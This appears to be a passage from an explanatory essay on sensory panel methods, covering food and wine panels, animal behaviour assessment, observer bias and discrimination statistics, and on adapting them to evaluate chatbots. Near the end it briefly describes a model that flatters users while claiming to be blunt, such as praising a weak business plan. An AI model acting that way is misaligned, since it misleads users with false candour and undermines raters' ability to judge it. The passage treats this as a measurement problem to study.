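Trained panels often separate products well while still disagreeing about them. Karolkowski, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Heat Treatment, Cultivar and Formulation Modify the Sensory Properties and Consumer Acceptability*, trained 21 assessors to describe gels made from faba beans, which can taste bitter or rancid. After 14 one-hour sessions, the assessors scored 12 gels twice on 17 attributes. They could perceive yeast, broth and mushroom but found each equally strong in every gel. They separated the gels on the other 14 attributes, but for 10 of those the interaction between assessor and gel was significant, meaning that assessors disagreed about how the gels differed.

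Karolkowski and colleagues conclude that the differences are valid despite this disagreement, because the product effects were also significant. That is reasonable for the panel's averages, but the ordinary ANOVA model they used does not show how many of the ten disagreements came from people like Ben and how many from people like Carla.

In their figures, the typical error in one assessor's score for the 14 attributes was 1.33 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A one-point gap between two gels therefore means little if it comes from one person on one day. Averaging over 21 people and two tastings reduces that part of the error to about 0.2 points, but does not remove the disagreement between people.

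López-López and colleagues examined individual scores from 14 assessors, who rated eight samples of olives on 33 attributes in three sessions. Some assessors disagreed on the order of the samples. For redness of skin, one gave a sample the highest score of all, while another ranked it second from bottom. Others agreed on the order but used a narrower part of the scale. Most of the unusual scores came from a few people on particular attributes. For example, one assessor scored greenness of skin far higher than anybody else. López-López and colleagues therefore suggest retraining those people on those attributes, which takes less time than retraining the whole panel.

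Software can now produce this diagnosis as a table with a row for each assessor and a column for each attribute. *Investigating the Sensory, Nutritional, and Volatile Properties of Two Local Sweet Cherry* (Frangipane, Costantini and colleagues, 2026) includes such a table for eight assessors. A plus sign means that an assessor separated the two cherry varieties and agreed with the panel, a minus sign that they separated them but disagreed, and an equals sign that they did not separate them. One assessor had a minus sign for bitterness, but this disagreement hardly matters because the varieties differed in average bitterness by only 0.35 points out of 10. A minus sign on an attribute that a company cared about would be more serious.

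### The risk of removing people afterwards

A panel leader may be tempted to delete a poor assessor's scores. In *Sensory Profiling of Burdekin Plum Leathers and Consumer Acceptability*, Chen, Olarte Mantilla and colleagues (2025) had 12 assessors score five dried fruit snacks made from different proportions of apple and Burdekin plum, an Australian fruit. One assessor's scores were less repeatable than the others'. After the researchers removed that person's scores, the samples differed significantly in dark fruit aroma, an attribute of particular interest. The researchers left the person out of the rest of the analysis.

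Poor repeatability is a good reason to exclude an assessor, but the researchers had already seen how the exclusion would change the result. With 12 assessors there are 12 ways to leave one out, and an analyst who tries them all has many more chances of finding a difference that is not there. It is safer to set the exclusion rule in advance and apply it to practice samples. Karolkowski and colleagues did part of this by checking their assessors on eight gels before the real measurements began.

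The analysis that Chen and colleagues describe also has no product×assessor term. Leaving it out adds any disagreement between assessors to the error, where many repeated scores can dilute it. For Ana, Ben and Carla, this would raise F from 0.75 to 5.25, enough to make the difference between P and Q look significant. The snacks ranged from 20% to 100% plum, so most of the reported differences are probably real, but a borderline one such as dark fruit aroma deserves less trust.

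Selecting good assessors from the data can be circular too. Gere, Bajusz and colleagues (2021), in *Discrimination Ability of Assessors in Check-All-That-Apply Tests*, asked 67 consumers to tick the words that applied to four biscuits containing different amounts of cricket powder. They then divided the consumers by how much each person's descriptions differed between biscuits. The 56 "good" discriminators separated the biscuits on 19 words, all 67 on 17, and the 11 "poor" ones on seven.

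Some improvement was likely, since the researchers had picked people for giving different answers to different biscuits. A group of 11 would in any case find fewer significant differences than a group of 56. Somebody who ticks boxes at random may also count as a good discriminator, because they will describe every biscuit differently. Serving the same biscuit twice would help identify them.

### How averaging rescues noisy raters

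Even raters who agree very little can produce a dependable average if there are enough of them. Suppose that the real differences between products have variance T, and that each rater adds a personal error with variance E. The reliability of one rater is then r = T/(T + E). When k raters work independently, their errors partly cancel out and the error variance of the average falls to E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore T/(T + E/k), which can be rewritten as

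R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It gives the following reliabilities for panels of different sizes:

| Reliability of one rater | 5 raters | 10 raters | 50 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can predict how foods taste, using more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based meat and dairy products. Untrained consumers rated how similar each product was to the animal version. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.077, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two consumers put a pair of products in the same order 54.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

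However, each product had at least 100 ratings, and the ranking based on their averages was fairly stable. Thomas and colleagues report a split-half reliability of 0.825, a measure of how well the results from one half of a panel match those from the other. The formula predicts 0.81 for 50 raters, which is half of 100. The match may be partly luck, because Krippendorff's alpha is not exactly the single-rater reliability used in the formula, but the two figures are consistent with the idea that average ratings can be reliable even when individual raters are not.

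These results also show that matching one taster is a low standard. The typical consumer ordered 65.0% of pairs the same way as the rest of the panel. The best AI system, working from ingredients, nutrition labels and photographs, scored 66.1% on the same kind of comparison, so it was about as good as one untrained person and much worse than a panel.

A company can therefore get a reliable average from many untrained people or from a few well-trained ones. To reach a reliability of 0.9, it would need about 108 raters with a reliability of 0.077 each, but only nine with a reliability of 0.5. This calculation does not show whether training raises reliability that much. Thomas and colleagues cite prices of $2,100 for a 20-person university panel and $18,000 to $85,000 for a consumer test run by an outside firm.

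The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it doesn't account for a mistake they all share, whether they are people or language models with similar training. A stable average may also hide disagreement between groups, like the two groups of cuppers who wanted different coffees.

### Wine judges who could not repeat a score

The best-known evidence against expert tasters comes from testing whether they score the same wine consistently. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines, including three glasses from the same bottle, and scored them as usual. Hodgson then compared the scores for the three identical samples.

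About 10% of the judges kept all three samples of the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% occasionally scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so the medals were probably least dependable for the highest-scoring wines.

This is strong evidence about competition scores, because the judges did their normal work and the duplicates were identical. It is weaker evidence about descriptive panels, which have an easier task when they score something like astringency against a prepared sample. The wine judges were rating overall quality, with no reference standard for "gold", and had to combine everything they noticed into one number. Still, their experience did not make their scores repeatable, and only the hidden duplicates revealed this. The same check would work with chatbots, by giving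 assessors one version twice under different names.

### White wine dyed red

Scores can also be wrong even when they are repeatable and many people agree on them. In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) first analysed about 15,000 tasting notes by three wine journalists and a winemaker. Each of the four used different words for red wines than for white wines. They mostly compared the smell of red wines to red or dark things, such as cherries and blackcurrants, and the smell of white wines to pale or yellow things, such as honey and lemons.

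Morrot and colleagues tested whether the colour itself was responsible by recruiting 54 winemaking students. In the first session, each student smelled and tasted a white and a red Bordeaux, listed words for their smells, and marked which wine had more of each. A week later, the students received their own lists in alphabetical order and two more glasses, one of the white wine and one of the same white wine dyed red. They generally described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red rather than those they had used for the white.

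The experiment shows that colour clearly influenced the students' choices, but not that experts cannot tell red wine from white, as people often conclude. The students never compared the dyed wine with a real red. They also had to assign each word to one glass or the other, even if both smelled the same. If two glasses smell alike, even a slight influence from colour can decide every answer, so the design does not show how strongly colour would have changed an intensity score.

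The dye may not have been completely neutral, either. Morrot and colleagues gave 50 other people a total of 300 triangle tests, in which a person tries to pick the odd one out of three glasses. They used opaque glasses and red light to hide the colour. People chose correctly 120 times, when guessing would give about 100. Morrot and colleagues report no significant difference, but guessing would produce 120 or more correct answers only about 1% of the time, so a few people could probably detect the dye. But such a faint trace is unlikely to explain why the students switched to words such as raspberry and blackcurrant.

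*Fake rosé news* (Wright, 2019) describes a later experiment with a similar result, in which the researcher Q. J. Wang had experienced tasters compare a white wine, a rosé and the same white wine dyed pink. The tasters judged the dyed wine to be more like the rosé than the white, and described it as tasting of red fruit.

Tasters who share an expectation of this kind could pass all three checks. They would separate the dyed wine from the undyed one, repeat their scores and agree with each other, even though the wines were almost identical. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the cue. Karolkowski and colleagues served bean gels under red light, and Chen and colleagues served fruit snacks under green light, so that assessors could not judge flavour by colour. For a panel assessing chatbots, the equivalent cue would be the model's name or the knowledge that one version is newer.

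### Halo effects

In a halo effect, one strong impression changes the scores for other attributes. For example, an assessor who likes a coffee may score it as sweeter than it is. The cause of a halo is harder to hide from the assessor than the cause of an expectation, such as the one about red wine, because it is part of the tasting rather than something outside it.

The bean gels may be an example. Some contained added salt, but all contained the same amount of monosodium glutamate, which produces the savoury taste called umami. The panel scored the salted gels as significantly more umami, even though the assessors had learned a separate reference solution for each taste. They may have let the saltiness influence their umami scores, or salt may make umami taste stronger, in which case they correctly reported what they tasted.

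Repeated tastings are one way to tell whether saltiness and umami scores are linked only in the food or also in the assessor's judgement. An assessor may score the same gel as saltier the second time, even though the gel has not changed. If the umami score regularly rises too, the two scores are probably linked in the assessor's judgement.

A strong correlation between attributes can come from the samples themselves as well as from a halo effect. In the study of plum snacks, a single dimension accounted for 93.6% of the variation in the samples' average scores. Samples with more plum were more sour, astringent and firm, while those with more apple were sweeter and dissolved more easily. An assessor with one general impression of "plumminess" might produce this pattern, but so would the recipe, since replacing plum with apple changes all these qualities at once. To distinguish the two explanations,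 researchers would need samples in which the qualities varied separately, such as a sweet snack with a firm texture.

### How much does training help?

Training seems most useful for qualities that people notice but cannot name. Karolkowski and colleagues asked 85 consumers to taste the 12 bean gels and explain why they liked or disliked each one. The consumers mentioned bitterness 208 times, a metallic taste five times and rancidity twice. The trained panel had also found bitterness easy to recognise but had needed a lot of practice with metallic and rancid notes.

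Yet consumers' liking fell more steeply with the panel's metallic and rancid scores than with its bitterness scores. One extra point lowered predicted liking by 0.31 for metallic, 0.32 for rancid and 0.18 for bitter. Karolkowski and colleagues suggest that consumers did perceive the metallic and rancid notes but described them with more familiar words, such as "pungent" and "sour".

If so, the trained panel explained the consumers' preferences better than the consumers could. The exact weights are less certain, because the unpleasant notes tended to occur together and there were only 12 gels. The equation can show that consumers disliked this group of flavours, but not reliably which one they disliked most.

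Long training does not guarantee agreement. The olive panel's members had wide experience of tasting olives and practised for three more months, including two months of hour-long sessions twice a week, but they still disagreed on many attributes, even how red an olive was. The faba-bean panel disagreed on most of its useful attributes after 14 hours of training. The students who described dyed wine as red were training to be winemakers, and Hodgson's judges were experts. General experience with a product therefore seems to be no substitute for practice with the specific attributes and standards a panel will use.

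Comparing hours of training with results across these studies doesn't show whether training helps, because some samples were harder to tell apart than others. The fruit-snack panel had only four hours of training and separated its samples on 19 of 23 attributes. The faba-bean panel separated its samples on 14 of 17, and the olive panel, which had the most practice, on 12 of 33. But snacks made with 20% and 100% plum are easy to tell apart, whereas the olives came from two varieties that the researchers had processed in the same way.

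A fair test would divide similar people at random into two groups. One would train with reference standards, while the other would spend the same time tasting the products without guidance. Both would then score the same new samples, including hidden duplicates. The difference between the groups would show how much the standards add beyond familiarity with the products. The Spearman-Brown formula could convert that gain into the number of untrained raters that one trained assessor replaces.

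## Have panel methods been used to describe behaviour?

No published study appears to have run a full trained panel on language models. The closest precedent is in animal welfare research, where observers have used a method from food research for more than 25 years to describe how pigs, sheep, dogs and other animals behave.

In Qualitative Behaviour Assessment (QBA), observers score how an animal behaves, using words such as "confident", "nervous" and "relaxed", whereas conventional observers count its acts, such as a pig's grunts. Wemelsfelder, Hunter and colleagues (2000), in *The spontaneous qualitative assessment of behavioural expressions in pigs*, give the example of a ewe separated from her lamb. She walks about with her ears pricked, keeps stopping to look around and bleats loudly. A tally could include all these acts without recording that she is agitated, which most onlookers would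 notice first.

Many scientists distrust such words because they consider them anthropomorphic, meaning that the words attribute human feelings to animals. Wemelsfelder's team first tested whether people would apply them consistently. They borrowed free choice profiling, in which observers choose their own words, from food research because a ready-made list might have pushed observers towards the researchers' own ideas about pigs.

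In the first study, 18 zoology and psychology students who had never observed pigs watched 20 of them, one at a time, in a pen with a squatting person. They watched each pig for four minutes, then had three minutes to write down words describing its manner. A month later they did the same with 20 new pigs. In both rounds the students agreed much more than chance would explain. The data recorded only whether a student had used a word for a pig, so in *Assessing the ‘whole animal’*, Wemelsfelder, Hunter and colleagues (2001) added a 12.5 cm line to each word, from "minimum" to "maximum", on which observers could mark how strongly a pig showed the quality.

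### Measuring agreement without shared words

To combine scores from observers who had all used different words, the researchers turned to generalised Procrustes analysis, as food scientists do. It starts with one table for each observer, with a row for each pig and a column for each of that observer's words. Suppose that Dora and Emil score three pigs:

| | Dora: bold | Dora: calm | Emil: timid | Emil: excitable |
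|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Pig 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Pig 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The analysis treats each table as a map of the pigs and first shifts the maps so that they share a centre. All four columns average 5, so subtracting 5 puts Dora's pigs at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4), and Emil's at (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, 2). It then rotates the maps, and turning Emil's through 180 degrees moves his pigs to (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). Finally, it rescales them. Doubling the size of Emil's map makes it match Dora's exactly, so the two described the pigs in the same way even though they had no words in common.

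Real maps never match exactly, and they have as many dimensions as the observer has words. The analyst adds columns of zeros to the smaller tables to make them all the same width, then looks for the shifts, rotations and scale factors that minimise

Σ ‖Yₖ − G‖²,

where Yₖ is observer k's map after the changes, G is the average of all the maps, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The average map is called the consensus. The total size of the maps has to stay fixed, because shrinking them all to a single point would otherwise give a perfect fit. With K observers, the share of the variation that the consensus explains is

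K‖G‖² / Σ ‖Yₖ‖².

This share, the Procrustes statistic, is hard to interpret by itself, because so much turning and stretching will make even unrelated maps fit fairly well. Analysts therefore rerun the whole procedure 100 times, randomising the scores each time, and compare the results. When nine students scored ten pigs in the 2001 study, the consensus explained 81.1% of the variation, compared with 61.6% for randomised scores. The gap was far too large to be due to chance.

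The calculation also doesn't take account of what the words mean. If Emil had headed his columns "bold" and "calm" but given the same scores, he would have disagreed with Dora about which pig was boldest and which was calmest, yet the fit would still be perfect. The last step is therefore to find the main dimensions of the consensus and see which of each observer's words correlate with them. In the 2001 study, seven of the nine students had "confident" as one of their two best words for one end of the main dimension, and the other two had similar words, such as "bold". The students' words for the opposite end included "timid", "wary" and "cautious".

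Wemelsfelder and colleagues also tested repeatability by showing the students videos of pigs they had already scored live. Correlations between the live and video scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. One tape accidentally showed the same pig twice in a row. Nobody noticed, and the pig received almost the same scores both times.

Scores for the same ten pigs on two different days matched less well. The correlation was 0.82 for confidence but only 0.35 for excitability. Because the students had scored identical footage so consistently, the researchers concluded that the pigs had changed. If so, one session could show how excitable a pig was that day, but not its lasting disposition.

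### Pigs on azaperone

Observers can agree and still be wrong, like the students who described dyed white wine as if it were red. Rutherford, Donald and colleagues therefore deliberately altered the pigs' behaviour in *Qualitative Behavioural Assessment of emotionality in pigs* (2012). They injected some pigs with azaperone, which farmers use mainly as a sedative but which had made sheep less emotional at low doses. They gave the others saline, which should have no effect.

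The researchers filmed the pigs in two standard tests of fear. In the open field test, 12 pigs each spent ten minutes alone in a strange pen containing a ball and a feeder. Each pig did this twice, three days apart, once on azaperone and once on saline, so that the researchers could compare its behaviour with and without the drug. In the elevated plus maze, 28 other pigs each spent five minutes on a raised platform with four arms, two with clear walls and two with only a low edge. Half of these pigs received azaperone and half saline.

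The observers were 12 master's students in animal behaviour and welfare with no special knowledge of pigs. They watched 16 practice clips and wrote down words after each one, ending up with personal lists of between 11 and 43 words. Over four days they then scored about 100 one-minute clips on every word in their lists. The researchers had told them the purpose was to compare behaviour in the two tests, and they did not know that any pig had received a drug.

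The consensus explained 49.7% of the variation, compared with an average of 25.3% for randomised data. The real figure was about 110 standard deviations above that average because the randomised results varied so little. The observers agreed on a general pattern, but about half of the variation was not shared.

That pattern had two main dimensions. One ran from nervous and unsure to confident and curious, and the other from calm and relaxed to agitated and angry. Pigs on azaperone scored higher for confidence in both tests (p < 0.001). The drug had no detectable effect on the calm-to-agitated dimension in either test.

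### What the drug test can prove

A deliberate change is a strong test of validity because the researchers know which animals differ and the observers don't. If the observers had imagined the differences, their scores would not have separated the two groups of pigs. The scores also changed on only one dimension, which makes a halo effect less likely. If observers had formed a better general impression of the drugged pigs, they would probably have rated them calmer as well as more confident.

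The scores showed that azaperone affected the pigs' behaviour, but "confident" was the observers' interpretation of that effect, and the experiment does not show what the pigs felt. Researchers think azaperone makes animals indifferent to their surroundings, and an indifferent pig might walk around a strange pen much as a confident one would. The observers could also hear the pigs, so they may have based some scores on grunting. Rutherford and colleagues regard validation as a process that no single experiment can complete.

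Earlier counts had already shown that azaperone changes how much pigs move, grunt and explore, and the researchers do not claim that QBA detects the drug better than counting does. But the observers' scores helped to explain the counts. Pigs that moved around more tended to score higher for confidence and also for agitation, so the amount of movement alone could not distinguish a pig exploring the pen from one trying to get out.

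Bodily measurements provide another check on observers' descriptions. *Intra- and Inter-Observer Reliability of Qualitative Behaviour Assessments of Housed Sheep* (Diaz-Lundahl, Hellestveit and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of cattle in transport. Animals that observers described as agitated and stressed also had a faster heart rate, a higher body temperature and more glucose in their blood than before the journey. These are signs of stress, but they don't show what an animal feels either.

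### Fixed lists for dogs and sheep

Free choice profiling is impractical for farm inspections because it needs several observers, and a pig's position in the consensus has meaning only relative to the other pigs in the same analysis. Inspectors therefore usually score animals on a fixed list of words, which one person can do alone.

Researchers often measure agreement on such lists with Kendall's W, which compares how observers rank the same clips. If m observers rank n clips,

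W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is found by adding up each clip's ranks, subtracting the average total, squaring the differences and summing them. W is 1 if everybody gives the same order and close to 0 if many observers' rankings are unrelated.

Stubsjøen, Moe and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of observer ratings*, had 22 veterinary and veterinary nursing students in Norway score 12 clips of shelter dogs on 20 words. Training consisted of about an hour's introduction and three practice clips, which the students discussed. In a similar study, Arena, Wemelsfelder and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a fixed list of terms for the Qualitative Behavioural Assessment*, had 11 people on an Italian course for dog trainers score 13 clips. The two lists had 11 words in common, with these values of W:

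| Word | Norwegian students | Italian observers |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Alert | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Depressed | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Curious | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Playful | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Relaxed | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Stressed | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Nervous | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Hesitant | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Bored | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Aggressive | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Among the other words, the Norwegian students agreed most on "expectant" (0.72) and "restless" (0.69) and least on "calming" (0.33), which referred to signals such as yawning and lip-licking. The Italian observers agreed most on "wary" (0.71) and "comfortable" (0.70) and least on "explorative" (0.47).

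The result for "depressed" shows that a word can work well with one set of clips and observers and badly with another. Both teams suspect that some words scored poorly because few dogs in the clips showed the quality. If hardly any dog is aggressive, observers have to rank clips that barely differ in aggression, and small differences in their marks decide the ranking. A panel might have the same trouble with a chatbot's rare but serious faults unless somebody deliberately included examples of them.

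Agreement was higher on the broad dimensions that the researchers calculated from all the words. For the Norwegian students, W was 0.88 for a dimension running from depressed and indifferent to curious and sociable, and 0.79 for one running from relaxed to nervous. Agreement was higher partly because combining many words cancels out some of the errors in each. Stubsjøen and colleagues consider the dimensions more important than the individual words, which is reasonable for judging a dog's overall welfare, but somebody who needs to know whether a dog is aggressive can't rely on agreement about its general mood.

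With only a few observers, W can also make agreement look better than it is. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is

r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1),

so with two rankings a W of 0.5 means no correlation at all. In the sheep study, two veterinary students, two welfare inspectors and two farmers scored 16 clips on 13 words, then scored them again a week later. All six repeated their rankings well for mood, with W at 0.89 or more. For arousal, which ran from bright to apathetic, the inspectors and farmers had values between 0.45 and 0.67, which Diaz-Lundahl and colleagues call moderate. The formula converts these to correlations between −0.10 and 0.34, so one inspector's second ranking bore no useful relation to the first.

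The two students both reached 0.93, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.86. They had helped to develop the word list and had practised with it on farms, so training may matter more for arousal than for mood. But they also co-wrote the study, and two people are too few to settle the question.

### Ranking and level

People may agree on which animal is more relaxed but disagree about how relaxed the animals are overall. Arena and colleagues found that their 11 observers largely agreed on how to order the clips, but on three of the four dimensions, three or four observers gave noticeably different average scores from the rest.

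This may explain why studies of people with different backgrounds seem to conflict. In *Assessing pig body language*, Wemelsfelder, Hunter and Paul found high agreement among pig farmers, vets and animal activists. Diaz-Lundahl and colleagues describe another team's study, which found that farmers saw pigs' behaviour more positively than scientists and city dwellers did. Wemelsfelder's team used free choice profiling, in which Procrustes analysis moves every observer's map to the same centre. This would remove any tendency of farmers to see all pigs as more contented.

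Written definitions may not be enough to get people to use words in the same way. In *The Power Is in the Word*, Heritier, Riemer and Gaschler (2023) asked 236 adults to match words for dogs' behaviour with their definitions, without showing them any dogs. On average, they correctly matched 33% of the 20 words in a German translation of the Norwegian list, and 50% of a new list of 12 words for dogs at the vet. Guessing would give about 5% and 8%. These low scores suggest that a panel needs examples as well as definitions, just as food panels need physical standards. They don't mean that the Norwegian list is useless, because its definitions overlap on purpose and the participants had no training.

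### Uneven practice

QBA has spread faster than standards for carrying it out. Czycholl, Skovlund and Forkman (2026), in *Literature review of the use of Qualitative Behaviour Assessment*, examined 193 studies that used fixed lists, on animals ranging from dairy cows to dolphins. In 49 of them a single observer did the scoring, and another 29 do not give the number of observers. Of the remaining 115 studies, which had two or more observers, only 43 report checking before data collection that the observers agreed.

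Training ranged from a discussion of the words to days or weeks of practice on farms, and many studies describe it poorly or not at all. Observation times ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. Most observers watched live animals, although several studies of pigs and sheep have found better agreement on video than on farms. The word lists for sheep and goats alone ranged from six words to 21.

The statistics varied too. Of the 93 studies that used principal component analysis, the usual way of reducing many words to a few dimensions, only 15 report whether their data were suitable for it. Some widely used scoring weights have a narrow basis, such as the example Czycholl and colleagues give of data from 17 German farms and three assessors. The review shows that readers can infer little from the name "QBA" about how carefully a study made its measurements, though it does not judge whether the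 193 studies reached correct conclusions.

### When observers know too much

Observers in the azaperone study did not know about the treatment, but an inspector on a farm can see what kind of farm it is. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) tested how much such knowledge matters. They showed veterinary students the same recordings twice, slightly altering the second version so that nobody would recognise it. The students received correct information about the animals with one version and false information with the other.

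What the students heard affected their scores in all three trials. They recorded a higher ratio of friendly to hostile contacts between pigs that they believed came from sociable breeding lines. They scored cattle as panting harder when they believed the day was 5°C warmer than it was. In the third trial, which used QBA, they saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens that were supposedly from an organic farm. The size of this last effect was related to the students' opinions about organic and conventional farming.

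Because the animals' behaviour was identical each time, the difference must have come from the observers. *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias* (Keaney, Jones and Mulder, 2024) later also found that students' expectations affected the data they collected. Published research may have the same problem. Kardish (2015) cites a survey in which 71% of studies on whether ants recognise their relatives did not report blind observation. It also found that, across research on kin recognition, studies that did not report blind observation had larger effects on average. That comparison cannot prove bias, because the studies may have differed in other ways.

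Uhlmann, Yochum and Ampe (2020) got a different result with fish. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, 436 people scored the reflexes of trawler-caught sole. Some clips appeared twice, once with the fish's true time out of water and once with 15 or 30 minutes added. Even people who expected longer exposure to weaken the reflexes did not give lower scores when they saw the longer time. Inexperienced raters with this expectation gave higher scores on one reflex.

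The most likely explanation is that the raters had explicit criteria. A "strong" tail-grab reflex, for example, meant that the fish struggled free and swam away, so expectations could affect that rating less than a rating of "content". But the experiments also differed in other ways. A number stamped on a clip may influence people less than the word "organic", which many already have opinions about. Explicit criteria also didn't guarantee agreement. Differences between clips accounted for 92% of the variation in scores for one reflex but less than 1% for another, in which raters had to judge how far the fish bent its body.

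Expectations do less harm if they shift every score equally. Diaz-Lundahl and colleagues cite a study of transported sheep in which information given to observers changed their scores but not how they ranked the animals. A developer comparing two chatbots can't rely on the same result. If assessors know which version is new and expect it to be better, the bias will favour that version alone.

### From pigs to language models

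Much of this applies to language models, and some of it is easier with them. A researcher can give two versions of a model the same prompt, or deliberately alter a model as Rutherford's team altered the pigs, and see whether blind assessors notice a difference. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so assessors would need several answers to each prompt, just as one day was not enough to establish how excitable a pig was.

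A panel for chatbots could also avoid the hardest question in QBA, because an assessor can score flattery by judging how a reply treats the user, without judging whether the model feels anything.

The main difference between the models and the pigs is that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, so a reply may sound frank or caring because raters rewarded replies that sounded that way. A model can also describe its own manner. It may write "to be blunt" and then praise a weak business plan, and an assessor who does not know what is wrong with the plan could easily score the reply as candid.

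## Can people tell two models apart?

A panel can't usefully score two versions of a model for flattery or candour if nobody can tell them apart. For this reason, sensory scientists often start with a discrimination test, a blind test of whether people can perceive any difference between two samples. Food companies run these tests after changing an ingredient, process or package.

Asking people whether two foods are the same or different works badly. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, explain that the answer depends on how big a difference a person needs before calling the foods different, which varies between people and over time. A cautious person may taste a difference and still answer "same". It is more reliable to make everyone choose a sample and count how many choose correctly.

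### Choosing one sample out of three

In a triangle test, which Morrot and colleagues used on their dyed wine, each judge must pick the odd one out of three coded samples. In a three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC), the judge also receives three samples but is asked about a named attribute, as in "Which is the sweetest?"

Somebody who can't tell the products apart has a one-in-three chance of being right in either test. If n judges all guess, the probability that exactly x of them are right is

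P(x) = C(n, x) · (1/3)ˣ · (2/3)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x judges from n. With 36 judges, guessing produces 12 correct answers on average. It produces 17 or more 5.8% of the time and 18 or more 2.8% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, at least 18 judges must therefore be right before a company can conclude that people perceived a difference.

Some of those 18 will have guessed. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives a correction for this:

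p_d = (p_c − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3),

where p_c is the probability of a correct answer and p_d is the probability that a judge really perceives the difference. If half the answers are correct, p_d is only a quarter.

The triangle test would need a small change for chatbots. A food company can pour two glasses from one bottle, but showing the same reply twice would reveal which reply was the odd one out. Judges would instead need two different replies from one model and one from the other, all to the same prompt. They could reliably pick the odd one out only if replies from different models differed more than replies from the same model.

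### Measuring the size of a difference

A statistically significant difference isn't necessarily large, because with enough judges even a tiny one becomes significant. Sensory scientists measure the size of a difference with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from signal detection theory.

The theory assumes that a product never tastes exactly the same twice, because saliva, memory and the food itself vary. The perceived sweetness of each product therefore forms a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the centres of two products' curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, people cannot tell the products apart. Someone choosing the sweeter of two samples is right 76% of the time when d′ is 1, and 98% of the time when d′ is 3.

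The same d′ gives different success rates in the two three-sample tests. In Bi and Kuesten's *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, a d′ of about 1 corresponds to 64 correct answers out of 100 in a 3-AFC but 42 in a triangle test. Suppose two glasses of ordinary lemonade happen to taste like a 2 and a 4 for sweetness, and a glass with extra sugar tastes like a 5. A judge asked for the sweetest glass correctly picks the 5, but a judge asked for the odd one out wrongly picks the 2, because the 4 and the 5 taste most alike.

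For the 3-AFC, the probability of a correct answer is

P = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)² dz.

Here φ(z − d′) is how likely the sweeter product is to have a perceived sweetness of z, and Φ(z) is the chance that a glass of the other product tastes less sweet than z. The formula squares Φ(z) because the sweeter product has to taste sweeter than both glasses of the other product.

Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation with 18 employees of a poultry research institute, who smelled paper strips dipped in a scented chemical. When one solution was about half as strong as the other, they were right 44% to 50% of the time when asked for the odd strip, and 67% of the time when asked for the strongest or weakest. The d′ values were much closer, at 1.2 to 1.5 for the odd strip and 1.1 for the strongest or weakest. Across all concentrations, the relationship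 between d′ and the strength of the solution did not differ significantly between the two methods, so the easier instruction had raised the employees' scores without improving their sense of smell.

The choice of test matters a lot for a small panel. With a d′ of 1, 36 judges would reach the required 18 correct answers about 97% of the time in a 3-AFC test, but only about 21% of the time in a triangle test. Asking "Which reply is the most flattering?" is therefore much more sensitive than asking "Which is the odd one out?", if flattery is what changed. A triangle test is more useful when nobody knows what changed, as with the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

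### A watermark that readers could not find

A text watermark is a slight bias in a model's choice of words that software can later detect. Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* (2026) describes an online quiz that tested whether people notice one. For each of ten questions, an open model wrote three answers, one of them watermarked with Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and readers had to pick the watermarked answer.

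The first 278 people averaged 3.92 correct answers out of ten, when guessing would give 3.33. If every answer had been an independent guess, an average this high would have been almost impossible. But the watermarked text was option A, the first answer, in six of the ten questions, and 51 people scored exactly 6, about three times as many as guessing would produce. Some of them probably clicked the first answer every time. Position can affect careful judges too. When Frijters gave people three identical strips, they called the first the strongest 46 times out of 108 and the last 22 times.

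After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, another 73 people averaged 3.4 correct out of 10. In total, they got 248 of 730 right. Guessing would get about 243 right on average, and would get at least 248 right more than a third of the time. Their true success rate was probably between 31% and 37%, and even 37% would mean a d′ (a measure of how well people can tell the options apart) below 0.2 in a three-alternative forced-choice test.

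The quiz was closer to a forced-choice test than a triangle test, because readers looked for a named property rather than the odd one out. They had no labelled example of a watermarked text to learn from, so people with practice might do better. The quiz was also informal, and Goedecke admits that anyone could have faked the scores.

By a later count, about 4,700 responses averaged 3.44 correct answers. That is roughly 500 more correct answers in total than guessing would produce, which is far too many to be chance but still a tiny effect. Goedecke suspects the excess comes from people who always choose A, which now scores 4. If one person in six did this, it would explain all of the excess.

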